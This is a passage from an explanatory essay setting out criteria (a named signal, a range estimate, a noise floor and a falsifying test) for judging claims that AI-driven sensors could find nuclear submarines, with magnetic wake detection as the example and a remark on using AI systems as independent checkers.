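People can test a named effect, which can make it more or less credible. Physicists understand neutrinos well enough to show that they would not reveal submarines from across an ocean. Nobody can test an unnamed effect this way, which is a reason to give it less weight.

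### What a claimant should supply

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI summarises Leopold Aschenbrenner as claiming that superintelligent AIs will use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. The claim doesn't specify what the sensors would detect. Anyone who wants others to rely on it should supply more detail. The proposal to detect submarines by the magnetic field of their wakes, discussed earlier, shows how far a specific proposal can be developed.

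1. **A named signal.** The claimant should say what the submarine or launcher changes, and what carries that change to the sensor. In this case, the moving water makes a magnetic field, which a magnetometer can sense.
2. **A range estimate.** Other people should be able to check how the signal weakens with distance and time. For the wake, anyone can redo the earlier estimate of the field close by from the wake's width and the speed of its water.
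3. **A noise floor.** The claimant should say how strong the background is and how often it imitates the target. Physicists can estimate the field that ordinary swell makes, but nobody knows how often other movements of the sea imitate a wake.
4. **A test.** The claimant should say in advance which result would show that the method does not work. Nobody has published a trial of wake magnetism against a submarine.

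Ord and colleagues suggest checking a theory about rare disasters against the smaller, more common ones it also predicts. Similarly, a method meant to find a slow, deep missile submarine should first be able to find a fast, shallow attack submarine, which is an easier target. If it fails that test, the harder one is unnecessary.

Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations independently, and appointing a "red team" to argue against the experts' conclusion. A government with a secret detection method could give both jobs to AI systems and keep the number of people involved small. But the checks would be much less useful if the systems were all copies of the same model, because they would probably make the same mistakes.
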